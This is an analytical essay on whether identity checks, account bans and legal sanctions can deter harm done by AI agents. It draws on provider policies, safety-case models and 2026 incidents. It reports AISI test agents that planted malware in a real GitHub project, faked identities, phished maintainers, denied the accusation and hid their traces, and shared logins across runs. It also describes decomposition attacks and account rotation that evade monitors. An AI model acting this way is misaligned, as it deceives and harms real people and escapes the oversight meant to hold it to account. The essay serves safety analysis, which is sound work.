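# Identity checks, account bans and legal deterrence when the actor is an AI agent

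## Why identity checks, bans and the law presuppose a person

Companies that host large AI models guard against misuse in two broad ways. They control what the model will do by training it to refuse certain requests and by filtering others. They also hold users to account by checking who their customers are, closing the accounts of people who break the rules, and reporting the worst cases to the police. Holding users to account works only if a person or organisation is behind each request and has something to lose. That was nearly always true with chatbots, but it is less certain with AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks by taking actions on computers. An agent can act under somebody else's name or do things its owner never asked for, and in principle it could keep running without an owner.

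### From act to sanction

In March 2026 a 25-year-old former bank analyst in Florida began writing to OpenAI's ChatGPT about the girlfriend who had just left him. Investigators say he described waiting for her outside her gym with flowers and a gun, and killing her if she would not take him back. According to NDTV's *Ex-Goldman Sachs Analyst Told ChatGPT He Wanted To Kill His Ex-Girlfriend*, OpenAI reported the conversations to the FBI, which gave the local sheriff's office two months of his chat history. Deputies arrested him six days later. In August he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and illegal use of a cellphone, and a judge sentenced him to eight years of probation.

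The case depended on connecting an act, an account, a person and a sanction. The act was writing the messages. OpenAI's records tied it to an account, and investigators traced the account to a person. That person could then be sanctioned, in this case with two days in jail, $100,000 in bail and years of supervision. Prosecution needs all four elements. A ban needs fewer, because the company doesn't have to learn anybody's name, but it works only if somebody cares about losing the account.

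Police can also use evidence gathered elsewhere to obtain a provider's records on a user. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) discusses a case in which an undercover agent had been chatting with the unidentified administrator of several child-abuse sites. The administrator told the agent about particular prompts he had given ChatGPT and the answers he got. The government quoted these in a search warrant application, and OpenAI handed over a spreadsheet of data. Pfefferkorn thinks this warrant was properly narrow because the quoted text was so distinctive that it was unlikely to match another user, but she worries about later warrants that sweep in everyone who typed something similar.

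OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2025) sets the terms on which a US agency can link an account to a person. The agency needs a subpoena, court order or warrant to get details about a user, and a warrant to get the user's conversations. Its request must identify the account unambiguously. OpenAI makes an exception for emergencies that involve a danger of death or serious physical injury. The ordinary procedure therefore works only when the account is already known, and the victim of a phishing email or a burst of hostile traffic usually doesn't know which account was involved.

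These measures often fail even with human users. OpenAI once banned a cluster of accounts that it linked to a Russian-speaking malware developer. The developer signed up with temporary email addresses, used each account for a single conversation about one small improvement to the code, and then abandoned it. A company learns little about a person from accounts like these, and closing one barely hinders its owner. Even when a company can trace an account to a person, legal consequences can fail to follow. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* mentions a San Francisco user who threatened the chief executive of Anthropic, another AI developer, in a chat with its model Claude. Anthropic notified the police, but no arrest or charge followed.

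### Acting on the person and acting on the request

An *accountability-based safeguard* is a control that works by identifying a responsible party and penalising it. The main examples are identity checks, account bans and legal sanctions. A *behaviour-based safeguard* acts on the request or the action, whoever is behind it. Examples include refusals, spending caps and classifiers (models that screen text for dangerous content).

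Developers generally plan to use both. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) sketches how a developer might argue that its safeguards keep risk low. The hypothetical developer trains the model to refuse and puts classifiers on its inputs and outputs. It also runs a know-your-customer (KYC) check, which verifies a customer's real identity, so that a banned user has trouble opening a new account. Users who keep making suspicious requests face a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and in egregious cases a report to the authorities.

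The same software often supports both behaviour-based and account-based controls. When a classifier blocks a request, it would have blocked the same request from anyone. The provider may also count the block against the account, and Clifford explains in *Preventing AI Misuse* that a user with enough blocks can get a warning, reduced access or a ban. The count matters only if the same party comes back under the same account.

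Safeguards look at the person as well as filtering the request, partly because the text of a request is poor evidence of its purpose. A vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner can send the same question about a virus, and anyone can add a false explanation. Anderljung and Hazell give another reason in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*. They divide misuse into three stages: someone gains a dangerous capability, the capability does harm, and the offender faces consequences and the victim gets a remedy. Measures at the first stage tend to hinder legitimate users too, so they prefer later measures where those are enough. Punishment comes at the last stage, partly to deter future offenders.

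Banking offers a precedent. The US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made banks keep records of who their customers were and what they did. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) considers similar record-keeping for AI companies. It also notes that when each company is left to police its own users, a banned user can move to another company's model.

The best argument for accountability is that even a weak monitor will probably catch someone who has to get past it many times. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* contains a clear version of this argument. Suppose that building a biological weapon takes 100 questions to a model, and that the monitor has a 5% chance of catching each one. The chance that all 100 slip past is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The developer therefore has a 99.4% chance of catching the user before the project is finished, as long as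 one catch is enough to end it. To make one catch enough, the developer would, under the proposal, ask users for something like a passport, ban offenders permanently and refer their cases to the FBI.

All of this gain depends on the 100 questions coming from one person who cannot start again with a new account. If each question came from a separate account and nobody could link the accounts, the same monitor would flag five questions on average, and the user would receive answers to the other 95.

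Clymer and colleagues also make the human assumption explicit, by treating a ban as a delay that uses up a person's patience. In their proposed evaluation, paid testers try to get dangerous answers out of the model. The testers keep their accounts, but every offence that would have led to a ban adds time to their score. The size of this penalty depends on how hard a separate team finds it to get round the identity check. The developer then compares the total with the time that a novice with less than $30,000 to spend would be willing to put in.

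### What an agent is, and what its provider can see

An *AI agent* is a language model run in a loop with tools. The model chooses an action, such as opening a web page or running a program, receives the result, and chooses again until the task is done. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways agents differ from older software. They act on the world directly, whereas a chatbot deals only with its user, and they can work from instructions that leave a lot out. An agent may therefore fill a gap in its instructions by doing something its owner would have forbidden.

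The *operator* is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and holds the account it runs on. The *model provider* is the company that hosts the model and logs calls to it by customer account. An agent's *subagents* are the other agents it starts and instructs. The *principal* is the party whose aims an action serves, usually the operator.

Agents also need *credentials* to use other services, such as email or a code repository. Credentials are passwords, keys or tokens that a service accepts as proof of identity or permission. A *borrowed credential* is one used by a party other than its owner, whether the owner lent it or the user found or stole it. An agent therefore typically has at least two identities, the account billed for its model calls and the credentials it presents to other services, and these need not lead to the same person.

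No single party sees both sides. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes the provider's view. For each call to the model, the provider can log the input and output text, the time, the session and the account. It does not see the agent's tools, the machine the agent runs on, or the agent's actions in the outside world. The operator's software may also have rewritten the input before the provider received it. A provider might see the model write a command to delete a database but have no way to tell whether the database existed.

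The victim has the opposite problem. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a badly configured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's service. That company cannot tell from the traffic which model produced it, let alone which account. Chocron and colleagues admit that investigators face much the same difficulty with human attackers, but think it is more pressing with agents because they work at machine speed across many services, sometimes with no human intending the result. Their analysis covers only agents that call a hosted model. If an operator runs a model on its own hardware, no provider has logs to search.

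Subagents make identification harder still, since a dozen of them may be identical copies of one model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends giving each running copy its own identifier and linking it to its principal. Identifying the copy does not establish whom it acted for, and investigators need to know both, as the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also stresses.

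### Three cases

How much of the chain survives depends on who, if anyone, wanted the harm.

**The operator intends the harm.** Chocron and colleagues cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for an espionage campaign against roughly thirty targets. This is ordinary misuse with a more capable tool. The operator tries to prevent others from tracing the act to an account and the account to a person, and can use spare accounts, borrowed credentials and work divided among subagents to do so. There is still a person who chose the harm and whom a court could punish.

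**An operator exists but did not intend the harm.** On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, written as if by a witness who recalled seeing someone matching the description. Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts and buying things, but not submitting forms. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7. According to Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, the police found the tip in their records, marked as spam, only after Anthropic told them.

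The false tip was traced to an account in this case because Anthropic was both operator and provider, and came forward. An outside operator might never have noticed. Sanctioning a person for the tip is harder still. CNA's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website* (2026) notes that under Pennsylvania law it is generally a misdemeanour for "a person" to *knowingly* give police a false report. There is no sign that anyone at Anthropic knew of this one when the model sent it.

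The same case covers more serious events. For example, OpenAI models broke out of a test and intruded into the AI platform Hugging Face, an incident Anthropic recounts in a review of its own similar incidents. The case also covers hijacked agents. If an agent follows instructions hidden in a web page, somebody did intend the harm, but tracing the account leads to the operator, who is also a victim.

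**No operator exists.** A model that copied its own weights to machines outside its developer's control, which is called *self-exfiltration*, could run there with no person behind its accounts. It might not have a model account at all, since a model with its own weights does not need to buy calls from a provider. If it rented servers, the rental account might be in an invented name, or in the name of a stranger whose credentials it had taken. A sanction would have no obvious target. Chan and colleagues observe that AI agents are not legal entities, and *Governing AI Agents (2025)* finds that the incentives, monitoring and enforcement used to govern human agents have no simple equivalent for AI agents.

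### Misuse and a model acting on its own

In misuse, a human principal uses a model to do harm, while in autonomous action the agent pursues something that no human asked of it. This distinction does not quite match the three cases, because an agent can act autonomously while its operator is paying the bill, and many unintended harms come from ordinary configuration errors and involve nothing we would call the agent's own aim.

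Developers design separate safeguards against malicious users and misaligned models, meaning models whose behaviour departs from what their developers intended. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for managing severe risks, has a list for each. Against malicious users, OpenAI would rely on refusals that withstand manipulation, monitoring, and limiting access to people it has reason to trust. The framework includes KYC under trusted access, for traceability and to keep banned users from returning at scale. Against a misaligned model, it lists evidence that the model cannot act autonomously or that its values are sound, oversight of its actions, and limits on its tools and credentials. Redwood Research also expects the solutions to misuse and catastrophic misalignment to be "mostly" separate, with some interaction.

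There is a decent reason to count on safeguards against human misuse to help with misaligned agents too. A misaligned agent may need help with something dangerous from its own model or another company's, and its requests go through the same filters as a criminal's would. OpenAI writes that the safeguards behind its "Robustness" and "Usage Monitoring" claims may also limit a misaligned model, but it does not extend this argument to trusted access.

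For classifiers, the argument seems right to me in principle, or at least it needs no assumption about who is asking. But OpenAI's "Usage Monitoring" also includes permanent bans and channels to law enforcement. These rely on accountability, so they carry over to a misaligned model only if losing an account would hinder it or if there is a person the police can pursue.

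## Identity checks and account bans: the costs they impose on people and on agents

How much a ban hinders someone depends mostly on how hard it is to replace the account. On most online services, a new account takes an email address and a few minutes, which is why the Russian-speaking malware developer whom OpenAI banned could discard each account after one conversation. Identity checks make replacement harder, because if every account requires a passport and the provider keeps a record of whom it has banned, a banned user needs somebody else's passport to return.

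Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote most of Redwood Research's proposal on catastrophic misuse, would require a passport check only for access to the most dangerous knowledge. The developer would leave biology data, especially virology, out of its main model's training and offer a second model with this knowledge through a separate endpoint (an address to which customers' programs send requests). Only customers of the second model would face the check. Greenblatt argues that the check makes it hard for one person to hold more than one account and lets the authorities prosecute a would-be bioterrorist.

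Much of the rest of his proposal depends on these two effects. The developer would ban people for trying to trick the model as well as for asking about weapons, and would consider suing them for breach of contract and banning their close associates for a time. The bans also protect the monitor. Greenblatt assumes that each monitoring model is about as easy to fool as Claude 2 or GPT-4, the leading models when he was writing. He still expects a group of such models to resist attacks, because attackers lose their access the first time a human auditor confirms what they are doing and so can't practise on the group. If they had a supply of cheap accounts, they could practise as much as they liked.

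Greenblatt considers the objection that more than 200 people might try to build a weapon this way. By his figures, each has about a 0.6% chance of getting through 100 requests unnoticed, so the chance that at least one of 200 people succeeds is about 70%. He answers that the company would track the number of cases, and would shut down the endpoint or spend much more on monitoring if the FBI had more than three open investigations into weapon-building with its models. This works if each case involves a different person. One operator with 200 identities would have a better chance of succeeding than 200 separate people, because each new account could continue where the closed one stopped.

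Greenblatt is less confident about identity checks against cybercrime. A provider can't put hacking knowledge behind a separate endpoint so easily, because its main model will probably need to be good at programming, and it may be unable to demand a passport from every customer of that model. He accepts that without identity checks "we might not be able to ban users effectively". His fallback is for the provider to estimate how much crime the model is assisting overall and introduce identity checks if the damage passes some limit. He accepts this approach because he thinks 100,000 criminal requests might do less than $100 million of damage, whereas a few hundred could be too many in biology.

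### Measuring what a ban costs

Clymer and colleagues describe how a developer could quantify the burden a ban imposes and use that to estimate the remaining risk. Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that covers the steps of a realistic plot. Paid testers, known as a red team, can reword or split up these requests and use other AI models to help. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards.

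In the main evaluation, the system notifies testers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded time, but doesn't actually ban them. Testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time searching for weaknesses, and the results would be more erratic. To set the size of the penalty, the developer runs a separate "ban evaluation", in which a second red team tries to get round the identity check. Some ways of doing that are crimes, which paid testers can't commit, so experts adjust the estimate to allow for them.

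Each tester's results form a curve that relates the time spent on evasion to the number of requests answered. The developer combines and extrapolates these curves to estimate E(r), the time a user must spend on evasion to get r answers. Without safeguards, a novice who can use Q answers a day would have r answers after r/Q days. With safeguards, the novice would need r/Q + E(r) days to get the same number of answers and have the same chance of success.

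What matters next is how many people would keep going that long. Experts estimate a "willingness to pay" distribution, f(t), for the time that would-be attackers are prepared to invest. They also estimate the number of attempts each year, a, and the expected damage from a successful one, D. If p(t) is the chance of success after time t, the yearly risk is

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates R for the model with its safeguards and again for a world without the model, and the difference is the risk the model adds.

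A made-up example shows how delays from bans can reduce the number of attackers who finish. Suppose a plot needs 100 answers and a novice can use five a day, so it would take 20 days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards adds 30 days, including time lost to bans, the novice finishes on day 50. If 60% of would-be attackers would persist for 20 days but only 15% for 50, the safeguards stop three quarters of those who would otherwise have finished.

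Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and several of its assumptions fit agents badly. One is that attackers have no use for more than a fixed number of answers a day, which is reasonable for a novice in a makeshift laboratory but less so for software that can work on many parts of a plot at once. Another is that the developer can take a month to respond when its safeguards start to fail. This is quick enough in the example simulation because human attackers are slow, so risk takes three months to pass the limit after somebody publishes a method that defeats the safeguards completely. Clymer and colleagues say that a month would be too long if an attacker could do great harm within days, and they leave such threats to future work.

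Clymer and colleagues think the developer needs to run the ban evaluation only once for a given identity check, whereas testers keep attacking the filters for as long as the model is in use. If agents become better at opening accounts, the penalty from the old test will be too large and the developer will underestimate the risk. The developer could fix this fairly easily by repeating the ban evaluation with each new generation of models and letting the second red team use agents.

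Deterrence is harder to fit into the method. The hypothetical developer reports its worst users to the police, but the model measures only time, so it can represent fear of arrest only as less willingness to keep trying. The safety case also assumes that the AI assistant can't cause large-scale harm by itself, so it leaves out harm that no operator intended.

### A worked example

A simpler calculation separates the cost of new accounts from the threat of punishment. For an operator who weighs costs against benefits, misuse pays when

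V > j + n·c + p·S

V is the value of the misuse to the operator, and j is the effort of getting past the filters. The operator loses n accounts along the way and spends c replacing each one. The chance that somebody identifies the operator is p, and S is the operator's loss from the sanction that follows. V, j, c and S are measured in hours of the operator's own work, so a fine counts as the hours it would take to earn the money.

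The figures below are illustrative. In each row, the misuse is worth 40 hours to the operator, getting past the filters takes 10 hours, and the provider closes five accounts.

| Who opens the new accounts | Cost of each (c) | Cost of all five (n·c) | Total before any sanction | Left over from V = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator, by hand | 6 hours | 30 hours | 40 hours | 0 |
| An unattended agent | 0.1 hours | 0.5 hours | 10.5 hours | 29.5 hours |
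| An agent, where each account needs a new verified identity worth 5.9 hours | 6 hours | 30 hours | 40 hours | 0 |

An operator who does everything by hand breaks even, so any chance of punishment makes the misuse a net loss. When an agent fills in the forms, the bans take half an hour in total and the operator comes out 29.5 hours ahead. The example favors the safeguards because it leaves j at 10 hours, which an agent would also reduce if it took over the work on the filters.

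The third row shows that an identity check can still make bans costly for an operator who uses agents. Opening an account takes some labour and, where the provider requires it, a person whose identity the provider hasn't already banned. Agents reduce the cost of the labour but don't increase the number of people. If an operator has to pay the monetary equivalent of 5.9 hours of labour for each new identity, bans cost as much as they did before. This holds only while the check can tell real identities from invented ones.

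Where identities are easy to get, punishment has to provide the rest of the deterrence, and p·S, the chance of being identified multiplied by the sanction, must exceed 29.5 hours. With a 2% chance of being identified, the sanction has to be worse than losing 1,475 hours, or about 37 weeks of full-time work. A prison sentence would easily be enough. With a 0.1% chance, the sanction would have to be worse than losing 29,500 hours, or about 14 working years, and many people would ignore a risk that small.

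Greenblatt's two reasons for checking identity correspond to c and p, and both depend on the same document. A genuine passport makes a second account expensive and lets the police identify the operator. If an operator gets through with a forged or stolen passport, the provider loses both benefits, so the identity check and the threat of prosecution are not independent layers of defence.

### Who bears the sanction

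When the operator intends the harm, the sanction S falls on the person who decided to go ahead, as deterrence requires. But an operator whose government refuses to extradite him may face almost no sanction, even if investigators know his name. And if an operator signed up with a stranger's documents, the stranger will get the ban and the first police visit.

When an agent has an operator who did not intend the harm, that operator still bears S, to the extent that the law imposes it. But nobody weighed S against the benefit of the harmful act. No one at Anthropic, for example, compared the value of a false murder tip with the penalty for sending one. The prospect of a penalty can affect only the operator's earlier decisions, such as how closely to supervise the agent and which tools to give it.

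If an agent has no operator, there is nobody to bear the penalty S, so p·S is zero however good the investigators are. The term n·c may still be above zero, because an agent that needs accounts has to replace the ones it loses. A ban then only delays the agent until it gets another account.

### What providers required in 2026

OpenAI has built something close to Greenblatt's arrangement, for hacking instead of biology. It began as Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI described in June 2026 as the "governance model" for Daybreak, its range of cybersecurity products. The access levels are now called Daybreak too. Ordinary customers get a model with its standard refusals, while approved customers get one that refuses them less often on work such as malware analysis. Individuals can apply for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue. Only organisations can apply for Daybreak Red, which adds models specialised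 for cybersecurity, and they need further approval to use the specialised model GPT-6 Cyber.

The verification company Persona runs a government ID check and other KYC checks on individual applicants. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device. OpenAI announced that from September 1, 2026 individual members would also need a hardware-backed passkey, a login secret stored on a physical device, but it now gives October 1 as the deadline for existing members. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't qualify. Members who stop meeting the requirement can lose their approval, and must then verify their identity again.

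The ID check connects a real person to the account when they apply, and the passkey makes the account harder to steal by protecting each login. This protection is worth having because a verified account gets fewer refusals, which makes it more useful to a criminal than an ordinary one. The passkey doesn't control what the member's software does after the login.

For organisations, the link between the check and the activity is looser. OpenAI approves an organisation, and an owner there switches on Daybreak for particular projects. A program gets access by sending the project's key and specifying Daybreak in the request. OpenAI gives instructions for "headless" requests, which a program sends with nobody at a screen. Fifty agents could share one key, and the organisation's approval would cover them all.

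Checking an account holder's identity links the account to someone who has agreed to the rules and can lose access for breaking them. It doesn't establish which process sent a request or what started that process. The check is enough for punishing a customer who deliberately misuses the model, but it is much less useful for preventing an honest customer's agent from doing something unexpected, because that customer would pass the check every time.

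OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers to resell their access, build it into products or pass it on to outside users. These rules are meant to keep the account holder closely connected to whoever uses the account. Customers promise to follow them, and are deterred from breaking that promise by what they would lose. GPT-6 Cyber also has a technical restriction that requires requests to come from network addresses on an approved list. This limits access to certain machines or networks, but doesn't distinguish one agent from another.

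OpenAI tells applicants in *Request Daybreak Access* that the identity and use-case questions "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and work alongside its other safeguards. After correcting a technical problem in the verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and asked some users to verify themselves again.

Anthropic checks identity more selectively. Its *Identity verification on Claude* says that users may have to show a physical government photo ID, and perhaps take a live selfie, for "a few use cases". When the checks began in April 2026, a spokesperson said they applied to a small number of cases with signs of fraud or abuse, as Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* reported. In June, Anthropic announced a privacy policy change that extended identity checks to appeals. SC Media's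 *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) explains that people with flagged accounts could verify themselves as an alternative to outright suspension. But Anthropic limited its most capable cyber model, Mythos 5, to selected organisations.

How an identity check affects the cost of a ban depends on when the check happens. A check at sign-up makes every new account harder to open. If the check comes only after an account is flagged, a dishonest user can abandon that account and open another. Anthropic's approach is easier on honest users, because most are never asked for ID and those who are get a chance to clear their names. But it raises c only if the provider also detects and flags the replacement account.

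Google's Gemini did not require ID checks of this sort in April 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude* (2026), and ordinary use of ChatGPT did not require them either. A banned user may therefore be able to switch to a rival's model without showing ID.

Companies have a reason to limit identity checks, because most of the burden falls on honest users, who have to give a third party their passport and a picture of their face. Some object strongly. The chat service Discord dropped its plans for age checks through Persona after its users complained, and Claude users raised similar complaints in April. A provider that checked everyone would make bans more effective but would probably lose some customers to providers that didn't.

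### Whether agents can pass the checks themselves

The calculation for an unattended agent assumed that it could open accounts. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined this assumption in *RepliBench*, a set of tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself and keep running on the internet. One task was to sign up with Amazon Web Services, which rents out computers, with simulated email and text-message verification. Another was to fool a simple KYC system with a fabricated ID and a matching selfie.

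The seven models that AISI tested navigated the websites of companies that rent out computers well. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Every model failed the know-your-customer (KYC) task. AISI concluded that an agent without human helpers would face significant barriers to using the ordinary financial system.

The failures of 2025 are weak evidence that a document check would stop an agent today. Many of the forged cards were crude drawings, and AISI noted that better image generators had appeared since it ran the tests. It expected later models to do substantially better, and models have improved a great deal since then. The test also covered only a simple check and invented documents, and an agent with a willing human accomplice wouldn't need to forge any.

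Many services don't ask for an identity document. By the summer of 2026 there was direct evidence that agents could open accounts on these services, and would do so without being told to.

### The July 2026 incident at AISI

Between July 25 and 28, 2026, AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure hacking ability. In 122 runs, agents built on seven models tried to find protected information in the networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 occasions, spread over 10 runs, when an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in a single run. Mythos 5 took such action in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

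In the most serious case, an agent concluded that a real open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub was part of its challenge. It submitted a change containing hidden malware, then invented several people to help get the change accepted. It used a second GitHub account to pose as another human user and endorse the code, according to AISI's technical report (quoted in Willison, 2026). It also emailed the project's maintainers under made-up names.

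Another GitHub user warned publicly that the code was malicious. The agent denied it, edited its earlier activity to look harmless, and considered coming back under a new identity. A maintainer rejected the change. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems through Tor, an anonymity network, and stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert. AISI has found no real-world harm.

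Agents also used accounts that other agents had created. One Mythos 5 agent publicly posted its own GitHub login so that agents in other runs could use it, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI had meant those runs to be separate. Later agents found and used the login and the instructions that came with it. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* adds that one agent wrote rules for the others about sharing a limited allowance of requests. Thubron's *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* reports that a GPT-5.6 Sol agent broke into a GitHub account that another agent had created. GPT-5.6 Sol also registered with six internet services and got past four of the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors.

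AISI stresses that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and can't say how common such behaviour would be elsewhere. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and, with the developers' permission, turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. The public can't get the models in that form. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or act on the open internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within the rules, although agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given that setup.

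AISI was also unsure at first whether the agents had understood that they were dealing with real people. Its October follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), replayed the situation in simulations, and the results made a misunderstanding less plausible. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its grounds for this were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

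The behaviour varies a good deal between models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic restarted the original run from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. In September AISI also found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of the same type in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

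Further identity checks would have added nothing in AISI's case, because Anthropic and OpenAI already knew exactly who it was and trusted it enough to switch off their filters. AISI had no wish to attack anybody, so the threat of losing its access couldn't have deterred the agents' behaviour. At most, that threat could have made AISI more careful about internet access and monitoring, which it has since tightened.

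The people behind the GitHub accounts did not exist. GitHub could close an account and remove the agent's posts, and it worked with AISI to clean up. But the agent was already thinking about its next identity, and opening an account on a site with no document check takes an agent little effort. GitHub could trace the invented users to a responsible organisation only after AISI told it about the agents' activity. In August, it was unclear whether any sanction would follow. The Cabinet Office, which oversees AISI, did not immediately respond to The Record's questions about police involvement or possible legal action.

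The shared logins also undermine the assumption behind account bans that each account's history belongs to one actor. On GitHub, one agent operated several accounts, while agents from separate runs used the same account. A warning or ban on any of those accounts would have applied to a username that different agents could start or stop using as the task required.

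## One task split among many subagents

An agent with a large job often hands parts of it to subagents so that several parts get done at once. The lead agent writes an instruction in ordinary language, and the operator's software starts a subagent, which is a new conversation with a model that begins with that instruction. The lead agent reads each subagent's result and combines it with the others.

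The operator writes only the first instruction in this chain. A model writes the later ones, and the operator may never read them. A subagent normally starts with only its own instruction, so it has no information about the purpose of the whole job unless the lead agent includes it.

Subagents don't usually have their own accounts. The operator's software attaches a key to each call, and the provider logs the call to whichever account owns that key. With one key, fifty subagents look like one busy customer. But the software could give each subagent a different key or send some calls to another provider. It could also use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. These choices determine how much of the task a provider can see and stop.

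| Where the models run | What a provider can log | What banning one account stops |
|---|---|---|
| One provider, one account | Every instruction and result, in one customer's history | Every subagent |
| One provider, many accounts | Every instruction and result, spread over customers who may look unrelated | The subagents on that account |
| Several providers | Only the calls to its own models | The subagents on that account |
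| Lead agent on an open-weight model, subagents on a provider's model | The subagents' tasks, but not the plan behind them | The subagents on that account |
| Open-weight models only, on the operator's machines | Nothing | Nothing |

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, 2026) built an attack in which an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, directed subagents running on GPT-5.2, a stronger model hosted by OpenAI. The lead agent received a hacking exercise and described each part of it to a subagent as routine engineering, so GPT-5.2 never received the full objective. One exercise was to recover a secret string from a recording of network traffic. The lead agent had one subagent list the files in a folder, another display a script, and another run a standard text-extraction tool on the recording. On a set of difficult exercises, gpt-oss-120b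 solved none by itself and 37–40% with the GPT-5.2 subagents.

### Hidden purposes and scattered decisions

A provider that checks requests one at a time can't detect a harmful purpose that only shows across several of them. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) defines a decomposition attack as a series of requests that are harmful together but not individually. In a harder version, every second request is harmless and unrelated to the task. Decomposition attacks defeat refusals and filters. They also weaken account bans, because a provider has no offence to count against an account when each of its requests looks innocent.

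Splitting a task also spreads responsibility along the chain of instructions. Take the price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's service. Suppose the operator asked for a daily price comparison, the lead agent told a subagent to finish by noon, and the subagent decided to send thousands of requests a minute. The operator owns the account and would lose it in a ban, but no person decided to send that much traffic, and the instruction that led to it came from a model.

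Permissions can be misapplied as agents pass them along the same chain. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it to anyone, so each handover needs its own check. A subagent can also keep running after the agent that started it has changed its plan, so an operator might cancel a job and still be answerable for what a leftover subagent does an hour later. Tokens that record each delegation could show who authorised what, but not that anyone foresaw the result.

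An operator who intends the harm knows the task's purpose and wrote the first instruction. If investigators find that instruction, the subagents' ignorance does not excuse him. His best protection is to run the lead agent on his own hardware, where no provider keeps a copy of the instruction.

### Measuring how well splitting works

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (first titled *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*), Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attacker gains by splitting up harmful questions. The attacker has a weak model with no safeguards and access to a strong model that refuses dangerous requests. The weak model breaks a question into harmless-looking parts, sends them to the strong model, and uses the replies to answer the original question.

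Older tests were unsuitable because weak models could answer the questions or strong models didn't refuse them. Brown and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 rewrite multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects to make them more dangerous. They kept a question only if several strong models that didn't refuse it gave the same answer, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet refused it, and weak models usually got it wrong. Of 4,800 candidates, they kept 50 biology questions and some on cybersecurity.

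Splitting the questions raised scores most for the models that refused most. GPT-5 gave the right answer to 1.3% of the biology questions when asked directly. An attacker who split the questions got 50.6% right, compared with 18.7% for the best jailbreak, a prompt designed to trick a model into answering. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, splitting raised the score from 3% to 46%, about the same as the best jailbreak. Splitting made little difference for models that seldom refused. OpenAI's o3-mini, for instance, scored 78% when asked directly and 81–82% when the attacker split the questions.

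These scores somewhat overstate what the attacker learned, because a guess can earn marks on a multiple-choice test while a refusal earns none. The gains were also smaller on the cybersecurity questions. But the attacker made at most twelve calls to the strong model per question, which is very little effort for an agent.

The split questions were also hard to detect. Brown and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random harmful prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. Llama Guard, a standard safety classifier, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on split questions. Training it on examples of these attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

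### Adding up evidence on one account

A monitor can do better by considering a customer's requests together. The simplest way is to reread the latest few dozen, but an attacker can ask many harmless questions so that the revealing requests are no longer among them. Brown and colleagues instead kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, however old, and had a classifier judge them together. With a larger model as the classifier, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. A smaller model improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. Padding with harmless questions still caused many more false alarms.

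All of this assumes that the provider can link a person's requests to one stable account. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could rotate between accounts, but argue that each new account takes effort and perhaps another means of payment, and that the switching may look odd. They suggest that providers make throwaway identities harder to get.

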